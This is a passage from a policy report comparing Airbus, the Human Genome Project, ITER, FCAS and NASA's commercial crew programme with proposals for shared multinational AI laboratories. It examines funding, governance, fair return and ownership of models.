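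The EU's plans depart even further from CERN. They include product development as well as basic research, and several sites instead of one, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. Switzerland, CERN's main host, might be excluded. A Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words, which seems fair judging by their own six features.

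### How Airbus grew from a partnership into a company

In the 1960s American companies built most of the West's airliners. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop a competitor, the A300, but the British government pulled out in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell. The French and German governments carried on. In December 1970 France's Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus formed a partnership, Airbus Industrie, and each took half. The Spanish manufacturer CASA joined a year later with 4.2%, and British Aerospace bought 20% in 1979.

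Airbus Industrie was mostly a sales and coordination office. The partners owned the factories and divided the work roughly in line with their shares. British factories made the wings, German ones much of the fuselage and Spanish ones parts of the tail. The French made the cockpit section and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. This gave every country skilled work and let each firm become very good at one part.

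It also made costs hard to control, because each partner was both an owner of Airbus and one of its suppliers. A partner with a 20% share that charged $1 million too much for its parts would gain $1 million as a supplier and lose only $200,000 as an owner. Every partner had an incentive to overcharge, and none had to show the others its full costs.

The French, German and Spanish partners merged into one group, EADS, in 2000. In 2001 Airbus became an ordinary company with its own factories and accounts. EADS held 80% of it and the British partner, by then called BAE Systems, held 20%, which it sold in 2006. EADS later renamed itself Airbus. France and Germany still own about 11% each and Spain about 4%.

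Airbus remained divided along national lines after the partnership ended. In 2006 it found that wiring made in Hamburg for its A380 did not fit the aircraft in Toulouse, partly because engineers in the two cities had used incompatible versions of the same design software. The company expected the resulting delays to cost it €4.8 billion in profit by 2010.

### Launch aid

Developing an airliner takes years of spending before the first sale, and governments covered part of this cost with repayable launch aid. A government lends the manufacturer money to develop a particular aircraft, and the manufacturer repays it through a levy on each one it delivers. If a government lends €1 billion and collects €2 million per aircraft, 500 deliveries return the principal. If the manufacturer delivers only 200, the government gets back €400 million and may be owed nothing more, a risk that a bank would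 charge a high price to take.

How much governments got back depended on how well each aircraft sold. The A320 sold in the thousands, and some governments kept collecting levies after Airbus had repaid their loans. The A380 sold badly, and when Airbus decided in 2019 to stop making it, the company had repaid only about a third of the €942 million that Germany had lent.

In the 1980s, Paul Krugman popularised an economic argument for this kind of support, using Boeing and Airbus as the example. Suppose the world has room for only one maker of a new aircraft. A company that has the market to itself earns 100, but if both enter, each loses 5. If Airbus expects Boeing to enter, it stays out. But if European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 for entering, it makes at least 5 whatever Boeing does, so it builds the aircraft. Boeing sees this and stays out, and Airbus earns 110, including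 the subsidy. The argument fails if Boeing has already spent the money to enter, or if the American government subsidises Boeing in reply.

Airbus caught up with Boeing even though Boeing did not stay out of the market. The table compares the two companies' deliveries, with Boeing's figures rounded for years up to 2000.

| Year | Airbus | Boeing | Airbus's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 39 | 300 | 12% |
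| 1990 | 95 | 380 | 20% |
| 2000 | 311 | 490 | 39% |
| 2003 | 305 | 281 | 52% |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 | 50% |
| 2025 | 793 | 600 | 57% |

Airbus took 33 years from its founding to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. Its recent lead is partly due to Boeing's troubles, especially the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. The early shares would be lower if the table included McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing took over in 1997.

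### The subsidy dispute

In 1992, the United States and the European Community agreed to limit government support for aircraft and capped launch aid at a third of development costs. Airbus then overtook its American rivals in deliveries, according to Rogelberg's *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026). In 2004, each side filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

The WTO found in separate cases that Airbus and Boeing had both benefited from illegal subsidies. Airbus had received launch aid on better terms than the market would have offered, and Boeing had lost sales as a result. Boeing's subsidies included research money from NASA and tax breaks from Washington State. Air Freight News reports that the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019, and allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American imports a year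 later. Much of the cost fell on people outside the aircraft industry, such as the French winemakers and German biscuit bakers mentioned in CBS News' *U.S. and EU reach deal to end damaging Airbus-Boeing dispute*. Businesses had paid more than $3.3 billion in duties by June 2021, according to Reuters' *U.S, EU agree truce in 17-year Airbus-Boeing conflict*.

That month the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. They agreed to finance their manufacturers on market terms and to be open about research funding, and planned to work together against Chinese state support for aircraft. They did not settle whether Airbus had to repay the subsidies it had already received, as a former American trade official pointed out in HeraldNet.

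The suspension was due to end on 11 July 2026. A month earlier, Corlin (2026) reported in *Senior MEP fears Airbus-Boeing dispute could reignite EU-US tensions* that nobody had agreed to extend it. On 7 July the Commission announced that it would keep its own tariffs on hold, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026). Air Freight News reports that the truce now has no end date.

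A new dispute over Airbus's funding had already begun. In late June the European Investment Bank (EIB) committed €3 billion to Airbus for research and development, starting with a €1 billion loan. *EIB commits €3 billion to Airbus to boost Europe's industrial base* (European Investment Bank, 2026) outlines the terms. Boeing asked the American government to find out more about the loan. On 26 October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that he still had no details and warned that the loan could break the 2021 agreement.

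The Commission insists that it does not. A spokesperson told Deutsche Welle that Airbus must repay the whole loan with interest, on market terms (iG, *O que está por trás do acirramento da disputa*, 2026). If so, the loan is safer for taxpayers than launch aid. But Airbus's finance chief praised the "very competitive" terms when the bank announced the loan (Dagens PS, *USA varnar*, 2026), and outsiders cannot tell how competitive they are without seeing the contract. By mid-November, the EIB's vice-president, Marek Mora, knew of no formal step by the United States. He attributes the complaint to the mood before the American elections (TASR, *Mora*).

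### Does the Airbus comparison hold for AI?

The strongest similarity between Airbus and a public AI consortium is the demand for another supplier. Airlines did not want to depend on Boeing, and middle powers have at least as much reason not to depend on American AI companies, especially after the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Airbus also shows that governments can bring a new competitor into an industry with very high upfront costs, if they are patient enough.

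A public lender would have much less time to recover its money from an AI model than from an aircraft. Airbus launched the A320 in 1984 and plans to launch its successor in 2030, according to Dagens PS. An airline that buys an A320 trains its pilots and mechanics on it and keeps it for 20 years or more, so a successful aircraft brings in money for decades. That income makes it possible to repay launch aid, which the 1992 agreement gave manufacturers up to 17 years to do. Repaying the cost of a $6.6 billion training run over 17 years would take about $32 million a month before interest. If customers stayed with the model for only one year, it would take $550 million a month. A lender would have to finance a long series of models and accept that some would never earn back their cost.

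Airbus and AI companies also have different kinds of customers. Airbus needed to persuade a fairly small number of airlines, and some of the first, such as Air France, were owned by its home governments. Its breakthrough in America came when Eastern Air Lines tried out four A300s in 1977 and then ordered 23. An order that size keeps a factory busy for years. AI companies serve millions of users and thousands of businesses, many of which can switch to another model within days. Governments could still promise to buy a consortium's models for public services, which might be a large and steady market. But the consortium would find it harder to keep private customers if a competitor offered a better or cheaper model.

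The spending gap is also much wider in AI than in aircraft. According to Dagens PS, Airbus spent $12.9 billion on research and development over five years, while Boeing spent $8 billion. Alphabet alone planned capital spending of at least $195 billion in 2026. Krugman's example offers little support for a European subsidy here, because the leading AI companies have already committed the money and would not withdraw from the market in response.

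Partners cannot divide a model as they divide an aircraft. Engineers can test a wing made in Wales and a fuselage made in Hamburg separately before joining them, but training adjusts all of a model's parameters together. Developers can spread the computing over several sites, but every site works on the same model and must constantly exchange data with the others. States could more easily divide the surrounding work, such as collecting data, testing for safety or building applications. Fair return would still raise costs, for the same reason that the old Airbus partners had an incentive to overcharge.

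Airbus's history also gives a reason to worry about racing. In December 2010 it launched a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, and the following year Boeing responded with the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that pressure to compete with the Airbus model had contributed to Boeing's failures. This happened even though regulators must approve every aircraft design before an airline can fly it. Most AI models need no such approval, so a new state-backed competitor could add to the pressure with fewer safeguards in place.

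A subsidised AI producer might escape the WTO rules applied to Airbus, since they cover goods and most AI companies sell a service over the internet. But the American government could still respond under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets it impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers unfair. Corlin notes that it was already considering using Section 301 in the aircraft dispute. The tariffs could fall on unrelated European goods, such as cheese or cars, even if the subsidised product were an AI service.

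## How have other pooled technology projects fared?

People who want a shared AI laboratory cite CERN and Airbus because both succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often pooling works. Hardly anyone cites the European Launcher Development Organisation. In the 1960s, Britain built the first stage of the organisation's Europa rocket, France built the second and West Germany built the third. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the member governments abandoned it in 1973.

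A fairer test would include projects that struggled and at least one where a government paid competing companies instead of pooling money with other states.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The closest thing to a direct race between a public consortium and a private company took place in biology. The Human Genome Project, which aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990. Congress was told at the outset that the work would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by NHGRI, the American government's genome institute.

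The Human Genome Project's targets of 15 years and $200 million a year had little basis in engineering. In *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, a participant in the planning recalls that the biologist James Watson chose 15 years as a compromise between 10 and 20. Watson wanted $200 million a year because a larger budget would be "a fat target" for cuts. The project finished early and under budget, but this is less impressive because nobody had known what the work should cost.

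In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the whole human genome in three years. Macmillan's *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?* gives the company's planned budget as $300 million. Celera intended to sell access to the data. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002), a leader of the public project, describes himself and its other leaders as "in various stages of shock, anger and despair". They feared that Congress would stop paying for something a company had offered to do.

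The public laboratories cut the DNA into large fragments, mapped the order of the fragments along each chromosome, and then sequenced them. Celera skipped the mapping. It broke the whole genome into small random pieces, read them with automated machines, and used a supercomputer to assemble them by matching their overlaps.

Celera's announcement quickly changed the public project's plans. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave the Sanger Centre near Cambridge enough money to sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth, although the trust was already considering a request to speed up, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* Later that year the project brought its final deadline forward to 2003 and promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001, as reported in The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years,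 to 2003*.

People still disagree about how much of the speed was due to Celera. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* describes a public effort that had sequenced less than 15% of the genome in 11 years before competition spurred it on. Others think the project would have finished early anyway, and both sides had access to the same new sequencing machines. American funding did not jump either. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* shows a rise of only 4% in fiscal 1999, the first full budget year after Celera's announcement, and 14% the year after. These totals cover much besides sequencing, so money could have shifted towards it without changing them. The best evidence for Celera's influence is probably the public project's decision to publish a rough draft first, which made most sense if a rival was about to publish one.

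The public project also helped Celera by giving away its data. In *More on the sequencing of the human genome* (2003), Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three of the project's leaders, calculated that about 60% of the sequence data in Celera's analysis, and all the mapping data, came from the public side. Celera's scientists had already rejected the charge that their sequence was not independent, in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (Myers, Sutton and colleagues). The two projects also had similar budgets. Pihl-Carey, a reporter for BioWorld, put the cost of the public working draft at about $300 million worldwide, the same as Celera's planned budget. The often-quoted $3 billion for the public project covered 13 years of work that included many things besides the draft.

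Under pressure from the White House, the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera announced their drafts of the human genome together in June 2000. Celera stopped sequencing after publishing its draft in February 2001. It had less reason to close the gaps in the sequence because its draft was already good enough to sell. The public project continued until April 2003 and cut the number of gaps from about 150,000 to fewer than 400. It spent $2.7 billion in total, in 1991 dollars.

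### Keeping twenty laboratories in line

The public Human Genome Project had 20 sequencing centres in six countries, though five of them, four American and one British, produced the most sequence. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, its scientists agreed to put new sequences online for anyone to use, preferably within a day.

This rule conflicted with what some governments wanted in return for their funding. Germany's research ministry had promised German companies three months of privileged access to data from the laboratories it funded. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the data-sharing rules, quotes a March 1997 letter in which the heads of the two American programmes warned that Germany was "not, in fact, participating" in the project if it kept this policy. By 1998 Germany had dropped the policy for its sequencing laboratories. Japan received a similar letter that year, and its main laboratory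 followed the rules without a formal change of policy. The project had no single owner, but its largest funders could threaten to continue without a member that broke the rules.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

For two years, companies had to pay Celera for data on the genes that only it had sequenced. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams measured how this affected later research. Celera had exclusive data on 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in her study. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial work, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who made a commercial discovery from it had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost this control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003. Its customers knew this would happen but, as Venter put it, "didn't want to wait for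 it."

Williams first compared Celera's genes with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per gene in the other group. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had targeted medically important genes first, so Celera's may have been less promising from the start.

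Williams dealt with this problem in two ways. First, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them picked up once Celera's restrictions ended. Second, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict which group they fell into, so the delay was close to random. Publications on the later group soon caught up, but knowledge of what those genes do stayed about a year behind. She estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

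Williams notes that this does not show the world would have been better off without Celera. If the first group of genes lost one year of research and the second group two, the total loss based on her numbers was 2,317 gene-years, or about one month for each gene in the genome. If Celera's entry brought the public sequence forward by more than a month on average, research probably gained on balance. This rough estimate treats all genes as equally valuable and ignores the cost of doing the sequencing twice. Governments could have had the speed without the restrictions by buying Celera's data and publishing it, an option Williams also mentions.

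Her result may not apply to other kinds of property rights. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research, possibly because a patent puts the sequence on the public record, while Celera's contracts controlled access to the data. If so, Celera's contracts are the closer comparison for an AI company that keeps its model on its own servers.

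### ITER

The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time. When they signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start up in 2016.

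By 2016 ITER had moved its planned start to 2025. In July 2024 its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, presented a new plan in which research begins in 2034, at an extra cost of €5 billion. TechSpot puts the cost before that addition at over $22 billion. Nobody knows the total, because members mostly contribute finished parts and each keeps its own accounts. In 2018 an American official estimated it at $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

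ITER's latest delay is shorter than the nine years between 2025 and 2034 because, according to its *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the 2025 start would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine. The reactor should now reach full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than planned in 2016, and begin using its real fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039, four years later than planned.

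Europe bears almost half the construction cost, and the other six members split the rest equally. Contributing parts lets each government spend its money at home and gives its firms experience with fusion technology. It also means that several countries make pieces of the same component. Europe and South Korea, for example, shared the job of making the nine steel sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel, which workers have to weld together to a tolerance of millimetres.

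ITER's central staff cannot simply move a late order to a better factory, because the factory is part of a member's contribution. When the design changes, they have to settle which member will pay. The machine also can't be finished until the slowest supplier delivers. If seven members each have an independent 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly of the ITER reactor over concerns about radiation shielding, as Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports. Later that year ITER announced that some vessel sectors were slightly the wrong shape and that cooling pipes had cracked. It had to take apart completed work to make the repairs.

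ITER's list of causes includes the pandemic, poor quality control, overoptimistic planning and parts that nobody had made before. It does not blame the division of work. Its largest magnet system has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the previous record holder, at CERN. A single owner would have faced most of these problems, but it could have replaced a supplier or settled a design change without seven governments having to negotiate.

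### FCAS and the dispute over who would lead

In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), and Spain joined two years later. Its core was a fighter aircraft that would fly alongside drones from about 2040. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, a Romanian report based on Euronews, gives the estimated cost as €80–100 billion.

Under the original agreement, the French manufacturer Dassault was to lead work on the aircraft, and Airbus, for Germany, was to handle the drones. The companies soon disagreed over control, revenue and patents. Dassault argued that it should be in charge because it knew how to build a whole fighter, while Airbus wanted a more equal partnership. Dassault also refused to give Airbus sensitive technical information, according to the German broadcaster ZDF. France and Germany also needed different aircraft, since France wanted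 one that could land on a carrier and deliver its nuclear weapons.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a last attempt at a compromise in March 2026 but abandoned the joint fighter in June. Világgazdaság's *Merznek nem tetszett, hogy csak kispados, sértődés lett a vége* (2026), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that Merz would not accept an arrangement in which Germany paid but had only a supporting role. German officials, who were not neutral, blamed Dassault's chief executive. The two countries still planned to jointly develop the digital network that would link aircraft, drones and satellites.

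Two days later, Airbus confirmed that it would lead a group of eight companies proposing a new fighter (AFP, *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday*, 2026). Six of the others are German. Dassault is developing its own aircraft for France. Much the same happened in 1985, when France left an earlier European programme, partly over who would lead it, and built the Rafale alone. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain went on to build the Eurofighter, so European states can build a fighter together if the partners accept how the work is divided.

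### NASA pays two rivals

The American government funded NASA's commercial crew programme without pooling resources with other states, and two companies competed. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to send astronauts to the International Space Station. In September 2014 it gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion. Each company was to develop a capsule, prove that it was safe and then fly up to six missions, and NASA wanted flights by 2017. Prices were mostly fixed, so a company that overspent would bear most of the loss.

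Both companies were late. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020 and began regular service that November. Boeing's first uncrewed test, in December 2019, failed to reach the station, and the company did not fly astronauts until June 2024. On the way to the station, thrusters failed and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after nine months in space instead of about a week. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the programme. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's guaranteed flights from six to four and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo.

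NASA's evaluators had rated Boeing's proposal above SpaceX's. If the agency had funded only the better-rated bid, it would have kept buying Russian seats for years more. SpaceX's contract cost $2.6 billion and was the one that worked. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat would cost $55 million with SpaceX and $90 million with Boeing. The inspector general also found that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million on top of its fixed price, partly to keep it in the programme.

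NASA could buy this way because it knew what it wanted. Engineers had built crew capsules since the 1960s, and the agency could test each design against detailed requirements before risking anyone's life. A government would find it much harder to write such a contract for a frontier AI model, whose abilities even its developers cannot fully predict.

| Project | Goal | Money | Who decided | Delay | Result |
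|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Sequence human DNA and publish it | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Several national funders, with the American and British ones dominant | None: over two years early | Nearly complete sequence, free to all |
| ITER | 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating | About €5 billion at first; later over $22 billion, plus €5 billion | Seven members jointly, each supplying parts | Start moved from 2016 to 2034 | Under construction |
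| FCAS | Fighter with drones by about 2040 | €80–100 billion planned | Three governments; Dassault wanted to lead, Airbus wanted a more equal partnership | Cancelled before a test aircraft flew | Joint fighter abandoned |
| Commercial crew | Astronaut flights by 2017 | Contracts worth up to $6.8 billion | NASA set requirements; each company designed its own capsule | First crewed flight about 3 years late for SpaceX, 7 for Boeing | SpaceX in regular service since 2020; Boeing not yet by late 2025 |

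### Fair return and divided work

The genome project split its work among 20 centres and finished early, while ITER is assembling its reactor at one site and is very late. The difference came from how much each project's parts depended on one another, not from the number of sites. If one laboratory was slow to sequence its part of a chromosome, the others could carry on, and a stronger one could take over its work. ITER's vacuum vessel cannot be used until every sector is in place.

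The same difference helps explain when fair return does harm. The genome project came close to fair return, because most funders paid laboratories in their own countries. This did little harm, since anyone could check a sequence for accuracy and compare costs between laboratories. ITER's members also keep their money at home by contributing in kind, but each member's parts have to fit everyone else's.

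The direct cost of fair return can be modest. Suppose four states each pay a quarter of a project that would cost 100 if every job went to the cheapest bidder, but one state's firms would then win half of the work. To give each state a quarter of the work, the project moves 25 units of it to firms that charge 20% more, which raises the total to 105. Each state then pays 26.25 instead of 25. If one state left because its firms were getting too little work, the other three would have to pay 33.3 each, so in this example fair return costs them much less than losing a member.

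If a protected supplier fails and the project cannot replace it, a year's delay may cost far more than the 5% premium. The European Space Agency has long had a fair-return rule, which Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out because it spreads work across too many suppliers. An AI consortium would repeat ITER's problem if it applied such a rule to its main training run, because partners cannot divide that run as they can the surrounding work.

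Pooled projects also need someone who can settle technical disputes. In the genome project the largest funders settled them, and in commercial crew each company controlled its own design. In FCAS, Dassault wanted to lead and Airbus refused to be a junior partner, and their governments could not get them to agree. The effect of leadership is easier to see in the European rocket programme, because the countries and the technology stayed largely the same from Europa to its successor, Ariane. After Europa failed, France paid for most of Ariane, and the French space agency managed it. Ariane reached orbit on its first launch, in December 1979. The engineers had also learned from Europa's failures, so leadership was probably not the only reason Ariane succeeded.

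A clear goal seems to help but is not enough. Everyone could tell whether the Human Genome Project's sequence was accurate or whether an astronaut had reached the International Space Station. ITER has struggled even though its target is just as precise. FCAS had to satisfy air forces that wanted different aircraft. A laboratory told to build "sovereign" or "trustworthy" AI could face the same problem, since its members might agree on the word but want different systems.

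These four projects are not enough to establish a rule. Four yes-or-no factors (one site, fair return, a single leader, a clear goal) can combine in 16 ways, and the projects cover at most four of them. Only three of the projects pooled money between states, and of those only the genome project has clearly succeeded. Even if those three were a random sample of pooled projects, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. They are not a random sample, because all three are large and famous, and smaller joint programmes that quietly succeeded or closed are much harder to find and count.

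## What shared AI laboratories have been proposed?

Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of researchers proposed shared AI laboratories in some detail. Five of their designs cover most of the range, from a European research body that would work alongside American companies to a single world laboratory that would replace them.

### A European laboratory with two kinds of team

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) gives the most detailed design. The paper, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a second version of the centre's 2024 report. It keeps the earlier budget and adds the boards, membership rules and legal form.

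Their laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that behave reliably and whose workings experts can inspect. They want it to work at the frontier one day and to help Europe's economy and security from the start. They reserve at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for basic science, such as studying what happens inside a model, because the pursuit of quick commercial results could easily crowd out slower research. The rest would go to training large models, designing hardware and building applications for areas such as electricity grids or cyber defence.

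The authors would organise research in the style of ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. An ARPA programme director has a budget, a few years and wide freedom to pay whoever can help solve a problem. At the European laboratory, a candidate for director would first spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts. If the management approved it, the director would have five to seven years to carry it out. The authors think the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only about one in ten programmes met its goal, because the successes would be so valuable.

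ARPA works through outside researchers, which suits exploratory work better than training a large model. Training needs a team that stays together for years and may produce secrets. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore add in-house teams, which would do the sensitive work at a secure central site. The laboratory could spread its outside programmes across many member states, so governments would get research at home without dividing up the main training run. This is a sensible way to handle the fair-return problem, but it may not satisfy everyone, because most of the budget would go on data centres and governments would compete to host them.

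The budget is €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is €10–12 billion a year, roughly eight or nine times what CERN's members pay. The proposal's estimate is that €400 million buys and connects about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so €25 billion would pay for some 310,000. The EU, member governments and private partners would provide most of the money at the start, and the laboratory could later earn some by licensing models and renting out spare computing capacity. Each government's share is still undecided. AI chips last about four years on average, so members would face another large bill soon after the first.

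Each member state would have one political representative on the governing board, and its share of the votes would depend partly on how much it had paid. Suppose the board had 30 members, with half of the votes split equally and half in proportion to payment. A state that paid 20% of the budget would have 11.7% of the votes, and one that paid 0.5% would have 1.9%. Under CERN's rule of one vote per state, each would have 3.3%. The founders would negotiate the exact majorities needed for decisions.

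The board would choose the executive director, admit new members and approve the biggest decisions about training and releasing models, but would not manage daily work. Two groups of independent experts would report to it. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and audit the laboratory's safety and security rules. Companies could advise, but only states would vote. The proposal openly puts politicians on the board because its authors expect governments to covertly influence a supposedly neutral one.

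The founders would be the EU states, the other countries in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join fully, with votes and access to sensitive work, or pay less and take part only in less sensitive research. The other members could suspend or expel a state that passed on technology without permission.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory share each model in one of the three ways Sastry and colleagues describe, depending on how dangerous the model is. It would publish its early models, license riskier ones to approved companies in exchange for funding, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines. The laboratory would therefore become less open, and so less like CERN, as its models improved.

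For the legal form, the authors recommend a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships between public and private organisations. The Good Lobby, which compared six existing models for the Centre, found this the best fit. Creating a treaty organisation like CERN would take years, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for Europe's public supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed. But in 2023 EuroHPC still had only 36 staff and was struggling to find specialists. The authors think it made matters worse by adopting restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require.

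Hoos and Irgens would probably not call this laboratory a CERN, because it would take private money and might give the European Commission a tie-breaking seat on its board. They consider independence from both industry and the Commission essential.

### A company instead of an institute

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Airbus for AI* that research consortia, including the proposed CERN for AI, have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They say governments have already paid for a series of language models that hardly anyone uses. Private firms with state support have struggled too. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France.

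One proposal is for a Public AI Company that would train frontier models and sell access to them. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain would each join through a "national entity", which could be a company like Mistral, a public laboratory like Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership. The national entities would share their computing, a brand and the expensive first stage of training. Each would then adapt the shared model to its own language and culture and run it in local data centres. The proposal compares them to national airlines, which fly the same aircraft under their own names.

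Each national entity would own its adapted model. It is less clear who would own the shared model on which these are based, or whether outsiders could download it. Public AI's short description of the idea emphasizes open infrastructure, while the full paper is more commercial. Tan and colleagues want open-source developers as allies but regard open source as a way to produce software, not a business model.

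The company's managers would decide what to build based on customers' needs. Members would have no permanent quotas, so work could move to whoever did it best. The proposal leaves the legal structure open. It mentions a merger like the one behind today's Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, and a loose federation, and says the answer will probably be "something bespoke". It also calls for clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails.

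Each member would be both an owner and a supplier, as in the old Airbus partnership, and so would have a reason to overcharge. Private members could also be sold. The paper criticizes the American chipmaker AMD's purchase of Finland's Silo AI, which had benefited from public supercomputers. A foreign company could likewise buy a national entity unless the entity's government blocked the sale.

Tan and colleagues estimate the cost of a trial but not of the whole company. Ten people would work for three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 46 graphics processors day and night. This would cost around $150,000 before salaries and should be enough to turn an existing open model into a simple product and see whether anyone wants it. The trial would provide little evidence about whether the company could train a leading frontier model, which they estimate would cost $2 billion,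 more than 13,000 times as much.

After the trial, governments could buy shares, promise to use the company's models in public services, or give it access to public data. They could also run their national entities as public utilities. A regulator would let each one recover the cost of its computing plus a fixed return. Suppose a utility spent $300 million on chips, wrote them off over three years and was allowed an 8% return. In the first year it could charge customers $100 million for the chips' loss in value and $24 million as its return, plus running costs. This would give investors a steadier income than a start-up does. But a company that earns a return on whatever it builds has a reason to build too much. The paper also acknowledges that the regulator would need forecasts that are very hard to make in AI.

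Later investment has weakened one of their arguments. In August 2025 they thought the time was right partly because speculative investment in frontier training had begun to taper off, but the following year investors put more than $200 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A partnership that leaves the details to its founders

The memo by Abecassis and colleagues adapts a table of strategies for middle powers from Tan and colleagues. The original table rates research consortia as uncompetitive. The memo drops that row and adds one for a multinational partnership, with favourable ratings throughout. A partnership run as a business might escape the original criticism, but the memo cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents without choosing between them, so it is hard to know which rating its partnership deserves.

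Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting of the memo. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, and Holger Hoos of Hoos and Irgens. They want middle powers to have guaranteed access to frontier AI and more influence over how the world governs it.

The partnership would bring researchers together at a few core sites, fewer than its member states, and spread some of the computing more widely. It might rent computing at first but would aim to rely on machines that its members own. It would fund many small experiments and a few large training runs rather than try to match American spending, and it would look for better methods as well as larger scale.

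Members could contribute money, computing, data or researchers. In return they would get licences to the results, either on equal terms or in proportion to their contributions. They would presumably disagree about which, since equal terms favour small contributors. The agreement would also have to cover trade secrets, because AI companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret and seldom rely on patents. This would make it awkward for a member to leave, because its researchers would still know what they had learned even if it handed back its licence.

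Abecassis and colleagues propose that member states oversee the partnership and that appointed managers run it. They do not name the founding members, set a budget or suggest a voting rule. They also let the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options. They left these questions open to avoid pre-empting governments' decisions, which probably also helped 29 people agree on a text. But disagreements over leadership and technical secrets helped to end the Franco-German fighter project, and the partnership's founders would still have to settle both issues.

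The paper also argues for having several owners because states with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model, whereas a single state can easily do so to keep its advantage. This difficulty would help countries that need access, but it would be a drawback if the model were dangerous and the members ought to withhold it.

### An American project with allies

The European laboratory, the Public AI Company and the middle-power partnership would all leave out the United States. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, instead proposes a shared laboratory that it would lead. The American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier systems together. The allies he has in mind include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The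 proposal develops an idea that Belfield had already discussed with Sastry and colleagues.

Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of spying is high. He therefore considers the American F-35 fighter programme a better model than CERN. The United States leads the programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies take part in one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, and affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and its place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion and admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

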